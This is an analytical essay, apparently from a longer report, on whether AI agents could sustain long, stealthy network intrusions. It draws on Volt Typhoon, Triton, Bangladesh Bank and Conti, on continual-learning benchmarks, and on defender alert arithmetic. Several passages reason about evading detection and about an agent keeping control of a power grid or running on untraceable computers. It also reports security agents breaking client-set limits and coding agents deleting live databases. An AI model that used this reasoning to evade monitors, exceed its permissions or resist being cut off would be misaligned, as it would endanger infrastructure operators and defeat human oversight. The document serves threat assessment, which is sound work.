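Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has spent years gathering this kind of knowledge. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 advisory from American agencies and their allies, reports that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Before breaking in, the group studied each network's layout and defences, its key IT staff and the usual behaviour of its users. Once it had working accounts, it did little except explore the network and keep its access working.

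The group returned to the same organisations repeatedly, often over several years. In one network it probably copied the central database of accounts from three servers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. It needed fresh copies because passwords change and employees leave. In a third case the group took an administrator's browsing history and returned about four months later for data that could reveal the same person's saved passwords.

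At one water utility, the intruders reached four important servers in nine months. One was next to the operational technology and held saved connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The intruders also took diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear from a file server, apparently at the same utility. Even this group learned partly by trial and error. According to industry reporting that CISA cites, it adjusted and repeated some of its commands, which made them look "exploratory or experimental".

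The same group was inside a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility from February to November 2023. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that it sought operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, which summarizes a trade-press article on the case, credits the separation between the utility's office and control networks with keeping the group out of the control network. That separation may have been imperfect. Dragos, the industrial security company that helped remove the group, lists mixed traffic among the utility's problems and found the group active close to the control systems.

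### What the group gained by staying

Volt Typhoon gained working accounts, documents about control-system equipment, and routes towards those systems. Dragos told SecurityWeek that the documents could help the group know exactly where to attack if it ever decided to. In 2025 an overlapping group, which Dragos calls VOLTZITE, reached engineering workstations at American pipeline operations. It took configuration files, as well as alarm data, which can show more than a diagram does, such as what happens when the pressure behind a valve rises. It also investigated which conditions would make the process shut down.

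CISA believes that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, so it probably spent much of the five years waiting, and learning the network may have taken much less time. The visits may also have been short. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group's sessions through its network of hijacked devices averaged about four hours. At one session a month, five years would amount to only 240 hours of connection. The real frequency is unknown, and reading the stolen documents would take more time.

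Accounts differ on how much the effort achieved. Kristina Walter of the NSA said in July 2025 that the group had "really failed" to remain quietly in American networks, according to The Record. But The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* describes Dragos' finding that the group kept attacking utilities through 2025, and some of its intrusions may never be discovered. By October 2026, researchers at the telecoms company Lumen had notified hundreds of victims of the activity Kapko describes.

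Both views could be right, because expelling intruders doesn't recover the diagrams they took. The Massachusetts utility changed its network's architecture to remove any advantage the intruders had gained. That makes a stolen network map less useful, but a utility can't replace its substations so easily. No one outside the group knows how well it understands these systems, since it hasn't openly tested that understanding by causing a disruption.

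### Facts, a usable picture and skill

An intruder who spends months in a network can store facts about it, build a usable picture of how it works, and become more skilled through practice. These are different achievements, as they are for a caretaker who takes over an old school. In his first week he learns that the boiler is in the basement and the gym key hangs in the office. By Christmas he has a picture of the whole building, including which way the hot water runs, so when the gym is cold and the hall is warm, he goes straight to the right valve. After two winters he can hear that the boiler is about to fail, though he couldn't explain how he knows.

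A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while an agent works. With good notes, the agent can store facts at least as well as the caretaker. It can also build a picture of how the parts fit together, but it has to do so again from its notes in each new session, and the notes may list every valve without recording which way the water runs.

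Practice is harder to replace. The agent's weights don't change as it works, so it can't develop the intuition that a person gains from experience. It can keep examples of past failures in its context, write a program to measure signals that a person would learn to recognize, or write instructions for its later sessions. Agents in *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) do something like this, creating and revising reusable skills as they work through 100 related subtasks. This should work well for any skill that the agent can express in words or code.

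The disadvantage may be modest in a network intrusion. A model starts with far more general practice than any new employee, and business networks are much more alike than old boilers are. Human teams also depend on notes. Over five years, people presumably left Volt Typhoon and others joined, and the newcomers had to learn about each target from files and colleagues.

### Whether agents improve with experience

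An agent that does well in its tenth week may have learned about the network, or it may have been able to do just as well in its first. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that many tests of learning have this ambiguity, because they use familiar settings whose rules a model may already know from training.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with it by giving agents environments with hidden local rules and running each agent both with and without its earlier experience. Their measure is

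normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

One of the six tasks resembles an intruder's early days in an unfamiliar network. The agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and odd conventions, such as listing prices in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

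The best system across the six tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, captured 25.4% of the available gain. Experience clearly helped it forecast sales and map radio signals, but made little difference in a codebase, in poker or in a set of epidemiological studies. In the database task, Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early wrong beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. An intruder's agent with this habit might keep planning around a server that the company had replaced.

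They conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 gained only 18.2% when it used a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons. However, it did as well with Mem0 as with the full history. Mem0 is a 2025 system that extracts and retrieves facts automatically. An agent can't keep months of work in its context, so the most encouraging result for a long campaign is the 23.9% that Sonnet 4.6 gained in Claude Code, which compacts the history as it grows.

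These tasks involved tens of problems, far fewer than a campaign would, and the models date from early 2026. Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods that update a model's weights during use. Such methods might let an agent learn in a way that is closer to practice, though a model that trained on findings it had invented would presumably learn those too.

More recent results are still modest. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on professional tasks designed by more than 50 experts. Each task has five levels, which an agent must pass in order, and the later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

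It is hard to tell how much that system learned, because an agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get nearly the same results, clearing 46% of levels and completing all five 24% of the time. The totals therefore don't show that experience made the later levels easier, but if those levels were harder than the first ones, a constant pass rate could itself be a sign of learning.

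### New hires and experienced staff

Time horizons compare agents with people who are new to a project. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks. But they know little about the project itself, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. People who did equivalent work in their daily jobs would probably finish sooner. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a capable newcomer 27 hours, but might take someone who had looked after the same system for years only a few hours.

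This comparison is fair at the start of an intrusion, when a human intruder is also new to the network. It becomes less fair over the following months as the human team learns the network. Suppose a job takes a newcomer eight hours, seven of them spent working out how the local systems fit together. A human who has already done that needs one hour, while an agent that has lost what it learned about the network needs all eight again.

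The difference grows over a series of jobs. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete ten eight-hour jobs in a row only 13% of the time. If it retained enough background to turn each into a one-hour job, it would complete all ten 77% of the time. The second figure assumes that background knowledge helps an agent as much as it helps a person, and the results of Asawa and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. Still, an agent that learned the target network well could get much further into a campaign without any improvement in its model.

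### Fast reading and slow cycles

Agents have a great advantage when the knowledge is already written down. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to read 10 million words of company documents. A hundred agents could share the reading and finish in an afternoon. METR wouldn't count a search through that much text as a long task, because many workers can divide it up.

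Understanding the network from its documents is harder to divide among agents. Each of the hundred agents has read one per cent of the text, and the explanation for the Thursday restart may depend on a maintenance contract read by one agent and a network diagram read by another. They can share summaries, but each has to guess what the others will need. Reading is probably enough for an intruder who wants to steal documents, but it is less likely to be enough for one who wants to control a plant, because the documents may leave out changes that operators have made since the plant was designed.

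Some of those changes show up only in the plant's behaviour. An intruder who watches for one week has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing an event that happens once a month. Seeing it again to confirm that it is routine could take up to two months. Quarterly maintenance and winter demand take longer to observe, and a faster model doesn't shorten any of these waits. An agent can at least watch continuously, whereas Volt Typhoon's operators apparently connected for a few hours at a time.

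An agent can learn some of a network's routines from logs instead of by watching them happen. If an organisation keeps its logs for 90 days, an agent could read about three monthly cycles on the day it arrives. Volt Typhoon took records of when users signed in, and CISA thinks it wanted them to study users' habits. However, logs include only what someone chose to record. They may show that an engineer signed in at 2am on the first Sunday of the month, but not that she does so to restart a faulty pump.

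The radio task in *Continual Learning Bench* separates the two kinds of delay quite well. An agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and has to map all 13 channels in use, but most are almost entirely silent during the first 30 scans. Four more appear in the next 30 and the rest after that. Asawa and colleagues found that their best system improved steadily as the channels appeared, so agents can learn by watching. But the system could hardly have completed the map from the first 30 scans, however quickly it analysed them.

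## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The longer an agent stays in a network to learn how it works, the more chances it has to make a mistake that it can't repair. The repair model in the section on small error rates assumed that fixing an error takes no effort and leaves no trace. That assumption is reasonable for a wrong total in the agent's notes, but not for a mistake that can't be undone.

### What an error can destroy

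An irrecoverable error can cost an intruder its access, its secrecy or the objective itself.

An intruder may lose access because repeated failed logins lock the only account it controls, or because it crashes the service through which it entered. Some locked accounts reopen after half an hour, and an intruder with three working accounts can do without one. But an administrator who restarts a crashed service may also update it, which may permanently close the intruder's way in.

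An intruder loses secrecy when a defender notices it doing something noisy, meaning something that stands out from the network's normal activity. This can happen even when the action succeeds. An agent that probes 3,000 machines in ten minutes may get a complete and accurate list and record a success, but the probing may also have alerted a defender and ended the campaign. The agent would have trouble learning from this error because it sees no change when an analyst opens an investigation.

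An error can also destroy what the intruder came for, such as a database it meant to copy. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that irreversibly deleted companies' live databases and other cloud infrastructure. Those agents were presumably working for the systems' owners, and an intruder's agent would usually know less about the systems it was changing. The owner may be able to restore the data from a backup, but would want to know who deleted it, so the intruder may also be discovered.

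### From an alert to expulsion

When security software alerts defenders to suspicious activity, they have to decide whether the alert is real and find out which machines and accounts the intruder controls before they can expel anyone. They then disconnect the machines, disable the accounts, change passwords and close the way in. If they miss one account, the intruder may return through it.

Software can take some of these steps by itself. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual computers for signs of an attack. Prinos and Brush (2026) worked with one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. By default, it can isolate a machine or restrict a user's account without waiting for a person.

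Most alerts lead to nothing, mainly because there are so many of them. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Sorting them may be getting harder as companies adopt AI themselves. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and only 5.8% of them pointed to real risks.

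Security products also tend to issue a separate alert for each suspicious step of an attack. Prinos and Brush cite a study of 37 vendors, which concluded that single-step alerts are too uncertain for the products to act on. Some steps produce no alert at all. Another study found that the detection rules of three vendors covered only about half of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. In a test of eleven EDR products, most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks.

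An intruder can survive many alerts, but the risk adds up. If each alert has a 2% chance of leading to expulsion, an intruder that sets off 40 alerts has a 45% chance of surviving, and one that sets off 200 has about a 2% chance. These figures are optimistic for the intruder because alerts are not independent, since an analyst who has seen five odd events on one machine will look harder at the sixth.

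### The Triton intrusion of 2017

In 2017, intruders in a Saudi refinery revealed their presence by triggering its safety system. Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant Saudi Oil Refinery* reports that earlier accounts had identified the site as Petro Rabigh, a complex on the Red Sea coast. US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, with conspiring to hack the refinery between May and September of that year.

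A plant of this kind has a control system that runs the process and a separate safety system that shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. According to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, the intruders already had access to the control system and could have used it to stop the plant. They went on to the safety system instead, which the security company FireEye took as a sign that they wanted to cause as much damage as possible. *Triton (2017)*, an entry in an incident database from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, calls this the first attack on such a safety system, so the intruders had no earlier example to learn from.

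The attackers reached a workstation used to program the safety controllers and used malware now known as Triton to reprogram them. The controllers have redundant processing units, and the system checks that the units' code matches. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems* quotes FireEye's finding that the code failed this check. Some controllers then "entered a failed safe state" and automatically shut the process down, and the owner began the investigation that exposed the intrusion.

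The intruders may have caused the shutdown by accident, although they were able to cause one deliberately. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests that they were exploring the system to learn how it worked for future use.

Even an unexpected refinery shutdown may not have immediately exposed the intruders who caused it. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the attack triggered two emergency shutdowns, so the intruders evidently still had access after the first.

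In a later intrusion at another facility, the same group spent almost a year in the networks before it reached a safety workstation, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. A failed check at that point would have put all that work at risk. An agent could make the same mistake, and skill at recovering from errors wouldn't help it much, because the plant would already be shutting down.

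### Adding irrecoverable errors to the arithmetic

Suppose that an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, that 5% of those errors are irrecoverable, and that it repairs all the others. Each step then has a 0.05% chance of ending the campaign, and

survival = (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^n

The campaign survives 200 steps 90% of the time and 2,000 steps 37% of the time. More generally, if e is the error rate, d is the share of errors that are irrecoverable, and r is the share of the remaining errors that the agent catches and fixes,

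survival = (1 − e × (d + (1 − d) × (1 − r)))^n

With e at 1% and d at 5%:

| Other errors caught and fixed | Survival over 200 steps | Survival over 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 5% |
| 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 37% |

If every error were recoverable, an agent that fixed 99% of its errors would complete 2,000 steps 82% of the time. If one in 20 errors is irrecoverable and the agent fixes 99% of the rest, its success rate falls to 30%, and fixing all the rest would raise that only to 37%. For an agent that fixes every recoverable error to succeed 80% of the time, no more than about one in 90 of its errors could be irrecoverable.

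The 5% is an assumption, and the true share must vary greatly from step to step. Changing a setting on a controller could end a campaign, but reading a document that the agent has already copied could hardly do so. If 1,900 of the 2,000 steps were harmless and each of the other 100 had a 1% chance of being fatal, the campaign would again survive 37% of the time. An agent's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether its campaign will survive, because that depends mostly on its error rate in those 100 steps.

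### Why retries mislead

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time looks much better if it can try again. Three independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But this assumes that a failed attempt leaves the network as it was. If a failure can get the intruder expelled for good, the benefit of retrying shrinks:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Three attempts at 60% each | Ten attempts at 20% each |
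|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 89% |
| 50% | 74% | 33% |
| 100% | 60% | 20% |

The weaker agent looks almost as good as the stronger one if the defenders tolerate any number of failures, but it is far behind once failures have consequences. A failure can also make the next attempt harder without ending the campaign. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 30% and then to 10% as the defenders become more alert, the chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is about 75%.

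Most cyber ranges don't penalise agents for setting off alerts, so each new attempt starts afresh. Prinos and Brush found out by accident what can happen when it doesn't, while studying AI agents that adjust a company's defences. To test those defences, they built a network of eight machines, protected it with Microsoft Defender XDR and attacked it repeatedly with NodeZero, an automated product for authorised test attacks sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

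In early trials, alerts left over from previous attacks led Defender to rate the machines as high-risk. It then isolated machines, restricted user accounts and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials and spread. Several attacks in a row produced almost no results. To continue, the researchers had to clear the alerts, reconnect the machines and reset the risk scores after every experiment. They also had to release the restricted accounts by hand.

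A real intruder can't ask the defenders to do any of this. However, Prinos and Brush don't describe NodeZero as a language-model agent, and it didn't try to wait for the alerts to go stale, so a current AI agent might do better or worse. Their result is better evidence about the defences than about AI agents, because the defences would presumably respond much the same way to any attacker that set off the same alerts.

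### How noisy AI agents are

Google's threat analysts found in November 2026 that attackers' agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes the attacks that the cloud security company Wiz investigated as "far from stealthy". The agents tried large numbers of passwords, probed everything they could reach, and labelled some of their own work as a security test. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes "distinct operational traces" in the campaigns Unit 42 tracked.

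Some operators of these tools were careless too. Google's analysts learned about exploit_agent, a framework that writes and launches exploits automatically, from a server that its operator had left exposed. Wiz could study one attack from both sides because the operator's logs had leaked.

These findings probably exaggerate how noisy agents have to be, because investigators mostly see the attacks that somebody noticed. Several of the tools were also built for authorised security tests, in which stealth often doesn't matter, so the noise may come more from the tools and the operators' priorities than from the models. Google expects the attacks to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

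The attacks have still succeeded despite the noise. McCarthy and Ramati count twenty more related incidents that companies disclosed within about three weeks, and Wiz's incident-response team was receiving three times as many requests for help as before. In one intrusion, agents gained full control of a cluster of servers even though Wiz's software detected their behaviour.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is not limited to attacks that somebody caught, because the institute ran the agents itself. Over two weeks, its staff tested frontier models on a separate copy of their own research platform with the same defences. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that should be off limits to such a researcher. One model found a five-step chain that led to other users' data, for less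 than £150.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. How noisy an agent appears therefore depends partly on the defender's tools. The staff were running the exercise themselves, so it can't show whether the flagged activity would have led defenders to expel the agents. The agents also began with legitimate access, so they may have had less reason to make the kind of noise that Wiz saw from attackers still looking for a way in.

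A better measure would be alerts per thousand actions, for both agents and human intruders in the same defended network. None of these investigations includes this figure.

### Checking an action before it happens

An agent can fix ordinary errors afterwards, but it has to prevent irrecoverable ones. Caldwell and colleagues studied a safeguard for authorised security testing in which a second, cheaper model approves or rejects each action before the agent takes it. The safeguard is meant to keep the agent within the limits a client has set.

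Caldwell and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,897 actions from 100 runs by security agents, on tasks designed to tempt the agents into breaking those limits. Professional testers judged that 7.7% of the actions, or nearly four per run, did so. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, where tasks aren't designed this way. Most of the violations presumably did no lasting damage, but an agent that ignores a client's instruction to leave a system alone could do so when the system is one it mustn't break.

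The best of eight judging models, GLM-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of violations that a judge catches with the share of its objections that are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1. Agreement among the human experts corresponded to 0.78, so even specialists often disagree about which actions are violations. When the judges saw only a general policy and not the client's request, they caught almost no violations. Checking an agent's actions this way apparently requires knowledge of the particular situation, and neither the agent nor its checker would have much of that in an unfamiliar network.

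If such a check prevented 60% of irrecoverable errors, survival over 2,000 steps in the example above would rise from 37% to 67%. But the errors it missed would tend to be those that looked harmless to both models. In the Triton intrusion, for example, a reviewer who didn't know that the refinery's controllers compared their code would have had no reason to object to the change that exposed the intruders.

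### Whether speed makes noise irrelevant

Intruders may not need to be quiet if they can finish before anyone responds. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, and quotes a warning that criminals will turn to attacks "faster than we can respond to". *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attacker in Sygnia's 72-hour case worked alone and would previously have needed weeks.

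Ord's half-life formula can describe this race as well. If defenders expel half of all noisy intruders within D hours, and the risk of expulsion stays constant, an intruder who needs t hours finishes in time with probability

0.5^(t / D)

When D is 24 hours, a six-hour theft succeeds 84% of the time, a 72-hour intrusion 13% of the time, and a 240-hour intrusion about 0.1% of the time. An agent that completed the 240-hour intrusion ten times as fast would succeed 50% of the time. But if the defences respond automatically and D is half an hour, even the six-hour theft almost never succeeds.

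Speed is therefore a much greater advantage against people than against software like Defender. Companies have reasons not to automate everything, since an automated response to a false alarm can lock out an employee or stop a program the business needs. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft advises customers to run new policies for 30 days in a mode that only records what they would have blocked.

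Speed matters most when defenders can't reverse the harm. They can't take back a document, for example, once an attacker has copied it. A ransomware agent like the one described in *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (Riley, 2026) has to stay undetected only until the damage is done. Stolen passwords are a less lasting gain, because defenders can change them once they know about the theft.

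Speed doesn't help much if a spy wants next year's emails, because the spy still has to be in the network next year. The same is true of an intruder who has to wait for a maintenance window or watch how a plant behaves in winter. In the example above, a noisy intruder would have almost no chance of getting through sixty days of waiting undetected, however fast it worked on the other days. An attack on infrastructure may need stealth at some times and speed at others. In Ukraine, avoiding detection mattered much less on the day of the power cuts than during the months of preparation.

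An agent that wanted to keep control of a power grid would gain the least from speed. It might seize the controls before anyone could react, but the operators would then know. They could disconnect machines, cut network links and work some equipment by hand, and the agent would have to withstand this for as long as it wanted to stay in control.

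## Mistakes made by human hacking teams

Human intruders often succeed despite making mistakes, so an AI agent doesn't have to be free of errors to match a capable human team. How many errors it can make and still succeed depends heavily on the target, because a mistake that nobody notices in one network can end a campaign in another.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, intruders in the network of Bangladesh's central bank ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from the central bank's account. They got away with $81 million. In a 2018 criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice blamed the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for the North Korean government.

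According to the complaint, the group was researching Bangladeshi banks by October 2014. It emailed the central bank's employees as a fictitious job applicant in January 2015 and had a backdoor in the network by March. On 29 January 2016, it tried to reach the system the bank used for SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send payment orders. It tried to log in at least four times, once under the name of a South American currency exchange it was also targeting. The bank had no such account. The FBI thinks the operators were running several intrusions at once and mixed up two victims, which is the kind of error an AI agent makes when it loses track of its state.

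None of this alerted the bank. In a Reuters investigation, Das and Spicer quote a Bangladeshi police official who said the bank had no firewall and connected its SWIFT computers through second-hand $10 switches.

On 4 February the intruders sent 35 payment orders, all without the name of the next bank in the payment chain. The Fed rejected them. The intruders added the missing details and sent all 35 again, and this time the Fed paid five, together worth $101 million. One of the five was a $20 million payment to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, but the intruders had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" (according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News) or "fundation" (according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*). Deutsche Bank, which was handling the transfer, queried it, and the money went back.

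The misspelling is the best-known part of the story, but it saved only that $20 million. Das and Spicer found that the other 30 orders, worth $850 million, attracted attention mainly because of the word "Jupiter". It was in the address of a bank in the Philippines, and was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions. A person familiar with the Fed's response called this a "total fluke". The intruders could hardly have known that the address would be a problem, so the intruders' largest loss in the campaign didn't come from what most people would call a mistake.

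The group obtained less than 9% of the money it asked for. The theft would fail a test that required all 35 payments, but the thieves presumably didn't consider it a failure.

### The second phone at FireEye

The SolarWinds intruders were far more careful. They were in the security company FireEye's network for several months before anyone noticed. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, as saying that the intruders might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week.

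In late November 2020, FireEye's staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, according to the congressional testimony in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), but the staff established that the employee hadn't registered a new phone. More than 100 FireEye employees then worked almost around the clock for weeks. When they had exhausted nearly every other lead, they took apart the company's SolarWinds software and found the backdoor.

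FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. Together with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy, it shut the backdoor down using a feature of the backdoor's code. This didn't remove the intruders from networks where they had already established themselves, but it made the backdoor very hard to use anywhere else. One phone registration had therefore damaged the campaign against every customer, though only after the intruders had spent months inside some customers' networks.

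It's hard to say whether registering the phone was a mistake or a reasonable risk. The intruders may have needed it to keep their access, and many companies would probably have ignored the alert. The Record reports that Senator Mark Warner thought the whole campaign would still be undetected without FireEye.

Another security company nearly found the backdoor that summer. Volexity (2020) reports that the same group got back into an American think tank after being expelled, then broke in a third time through SolarWinds software in June and July. According to Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020), Volexity suspected the SolarWinds server but didn't report the breach to SolarWinds because it couldn't work out exactly how the intruders had got in. They kept their backdoor for about five more months.

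Intruders at Bangladesh Bank tried to log in to the most sensitive system under another victim's name, and nobody reacted. The team that broke into FireEye made a smaller error, doing something that employees do every week, but faced much worse consequences because of who was monitoring the network.

### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry resembles an unaided agent more than the other cases do, because it ran without an operator once released. It was a worm that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, including some in British hospitals. The US government also attributes WannaCry to the Lazarus Group.

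Each copy of the worm first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut itself down if it got a reply. A British researcher known as MalwareTech noticed the address that afternoon and registered it, as he often did to track infections. This stopped the worm, though he didn't know it yet. He recalls in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that an employee first told him the registration had set off the encryption. He ran the worm again to check, and was delighted to find that it encrypted his test machine only when he blocked the address.

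He thinks the hackers added the check to stop researchers from studying the worm, and didn't consider what would happen if someone registered the address. He warned at the time that they could release a corrected version, but the copies already spreading kept the fault. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that used a different address but had the same weakness.

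The worm also handled payments badly. According to the complaint, it had no automatic way to match a payment to the victim who made it, so paying generally didn't recover the files. *WannaCry Ransoms Suddenly Leave Attackers’ Bitcoin Wallets* (Meyer, 2017) reports that the ransoms came to only about $140,000. That is at most 70 cents per infected computer. The attackers may have been in a hurry, since some of the worm's code probably came from a program that a security company had published three days before the attack. But RUSI's *WannaCry Ransomware* raises the possibility that they cared more about provocation than money, in which case they achieved most of their aim within hours.

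An AI agent in the worm's place might have done better. If it had stayed in contact with its copies, it could have noticed that they had all stopped, and it could have looked for the reason.

### Intruders who gave away their identities

Many of the best-known mistakes by state hackers exposed their identities but didn't stop their operations. In 2013, Mandiant named three members of a Chinese military unit that it called APT1. Mother Jones' *Meet the 3 Chinese Hackers Pwned by Mandiant* (2013) reports that one had signed a piece of malware with his nickname, UglyGorilla, in 2007, and that Mandiant traced another to a Shanghai mobile number. CRN's *Mandiant* reports that the group switched to new tools and servers after the exposure and continued operating.

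In 2016, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, posed as a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 to publish files stolen from the US Democratic Party. *'Lone DNC Hacker' Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up* (The Daily Beast, 2018) reports, citing an unnamed source, that an officer once forgot to turn on the service that hid his location, which left a Moscow IP address in a social media company's records. US prosecutors charged 12 officers in July 2018, about 20 months after the election the leaks targeted.

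In April 2018, a GRU team failed to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Four officers parked a hired car full of wifi-hacking equipment beside the building, but Dutch intelligence had been watching them for two days and put them on a plane before they could break in. The officers had been careful enough to take their rubbish away from their hotel. But according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, one of them was carrying a receipt for a taxi to the airport from the street behind a GRU barracks. Records on a laptop also placed its owner, Evgenii Serebriakov, near earlier targets in Switzerland and Malaysia. These slips exposed the officers' unit and its past work, but the surveillance ended the operation.

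Being caught evidently did not ruin Serebriakov's career. By 2022, he commanded Sandworm, the GRU group that had attacked Ukraine's power grid, according to a Wired report cited in Synack's *Sandworm’s kingpin, a CISA ransomware pilot and pandemic scams*.

The US government names hackers partly to deter others, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks* (2018). This should work best on people the police can arrest. A GRU officer who stays in Russia faces sanctions and can't safely travel to many countries, but he can keep working. A mistake that reveals his name therefore harms him much less than one that alerts the victim.

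Nobody can arrest an AI agent either, but identifying it could still end its campaign. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company can cut it off as soon as it learns which account is responsible. An agent that controlled its own copy of the model on untraceable computers would be closer to the GRU officer's position.

### Daily work at Conti

Investigators usually reconstruct intruders' mistakes from the traces left behind. The ransomware gang Conti is an exception, because a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of its internal messages in 2022. Krebs on Security (2022) describes an organisation with separate departments for programming, testing, servers and intrusions, and a human resources office that was always hiring. Conti had 87 salaried employees at the end of July 2021.

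The messages show constant disorganization. Several times a week, staff asked for money to pay overdue bills for servers and web addresses. In September 2020, one employee forgot to renew an address and thought the gang had probably lost the infected computers it controlled through that address. Krebs found that such oversights repeatedly made Conti lose computers it could have held to ransom. A manager complained that staff sometimes left victims waiting half a day for a reply. Low-level employees burned out and quit, and the gang dismissed others after its own security breaches.

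Yet Krebs calls Conti "highly effective — if also remarkably inefficient". *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of more than 168,000 of the gang's messages, notes that Conti ranked among the top three ransomware groups in both 2020 and 2021, by number of victims and by ransoms. The damage from its May 2021 attack on Ireland's health service took four months to repair and cost an estimated $600 million or more.

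A public statement supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought Conti down. The group made the statement on 25 February 2022, and the leaks began two days later, according to The Nightly's *Conti leaks*.

### What each mistake cost

| Consequence | Mistakes | What the intruders had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the campaign or crippled it | The phone at FireEye, WannaCry's kill switch, Conti's statement on Ukraine | Months of spying, worldwide disruption, two years of ransoms |
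| Exposed the people behind it | UglyGorilla's signature, Guccifer 2.0's Moscow address, the currency exchange's name at Bangladesh Bank | Most or all of what they wanted |
| Cost only time or money | Incomplete payment orders, the misspelled foundation, Conti's unpaid bills | The campaign continued |

The mistakes in the first row weren't obviously worse than the others when the intruders made them. An agent that judged its actions by how strange they looked would probably have rated the currency exchange's name as riskier than a new phone. It could therefore badly misjudge which steps are dangerous, as the Triton intruders apparently did.

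Even the mistakes that ended a campaign mostly came too late to save the victims. A thief or a spy can therefore succeed despite such a mistake, but an agent trying to keep control of a power grid would fail.

### How teams absorb mistakes

The intruders could easily correct the rejected payment orders because the rejection revealed an error they knew how to fix. Current agents are good at correcting such errors. Other mistakes give no such signal, so teams rely on review, specialisation, spare footholds and patience to catch or survive them.

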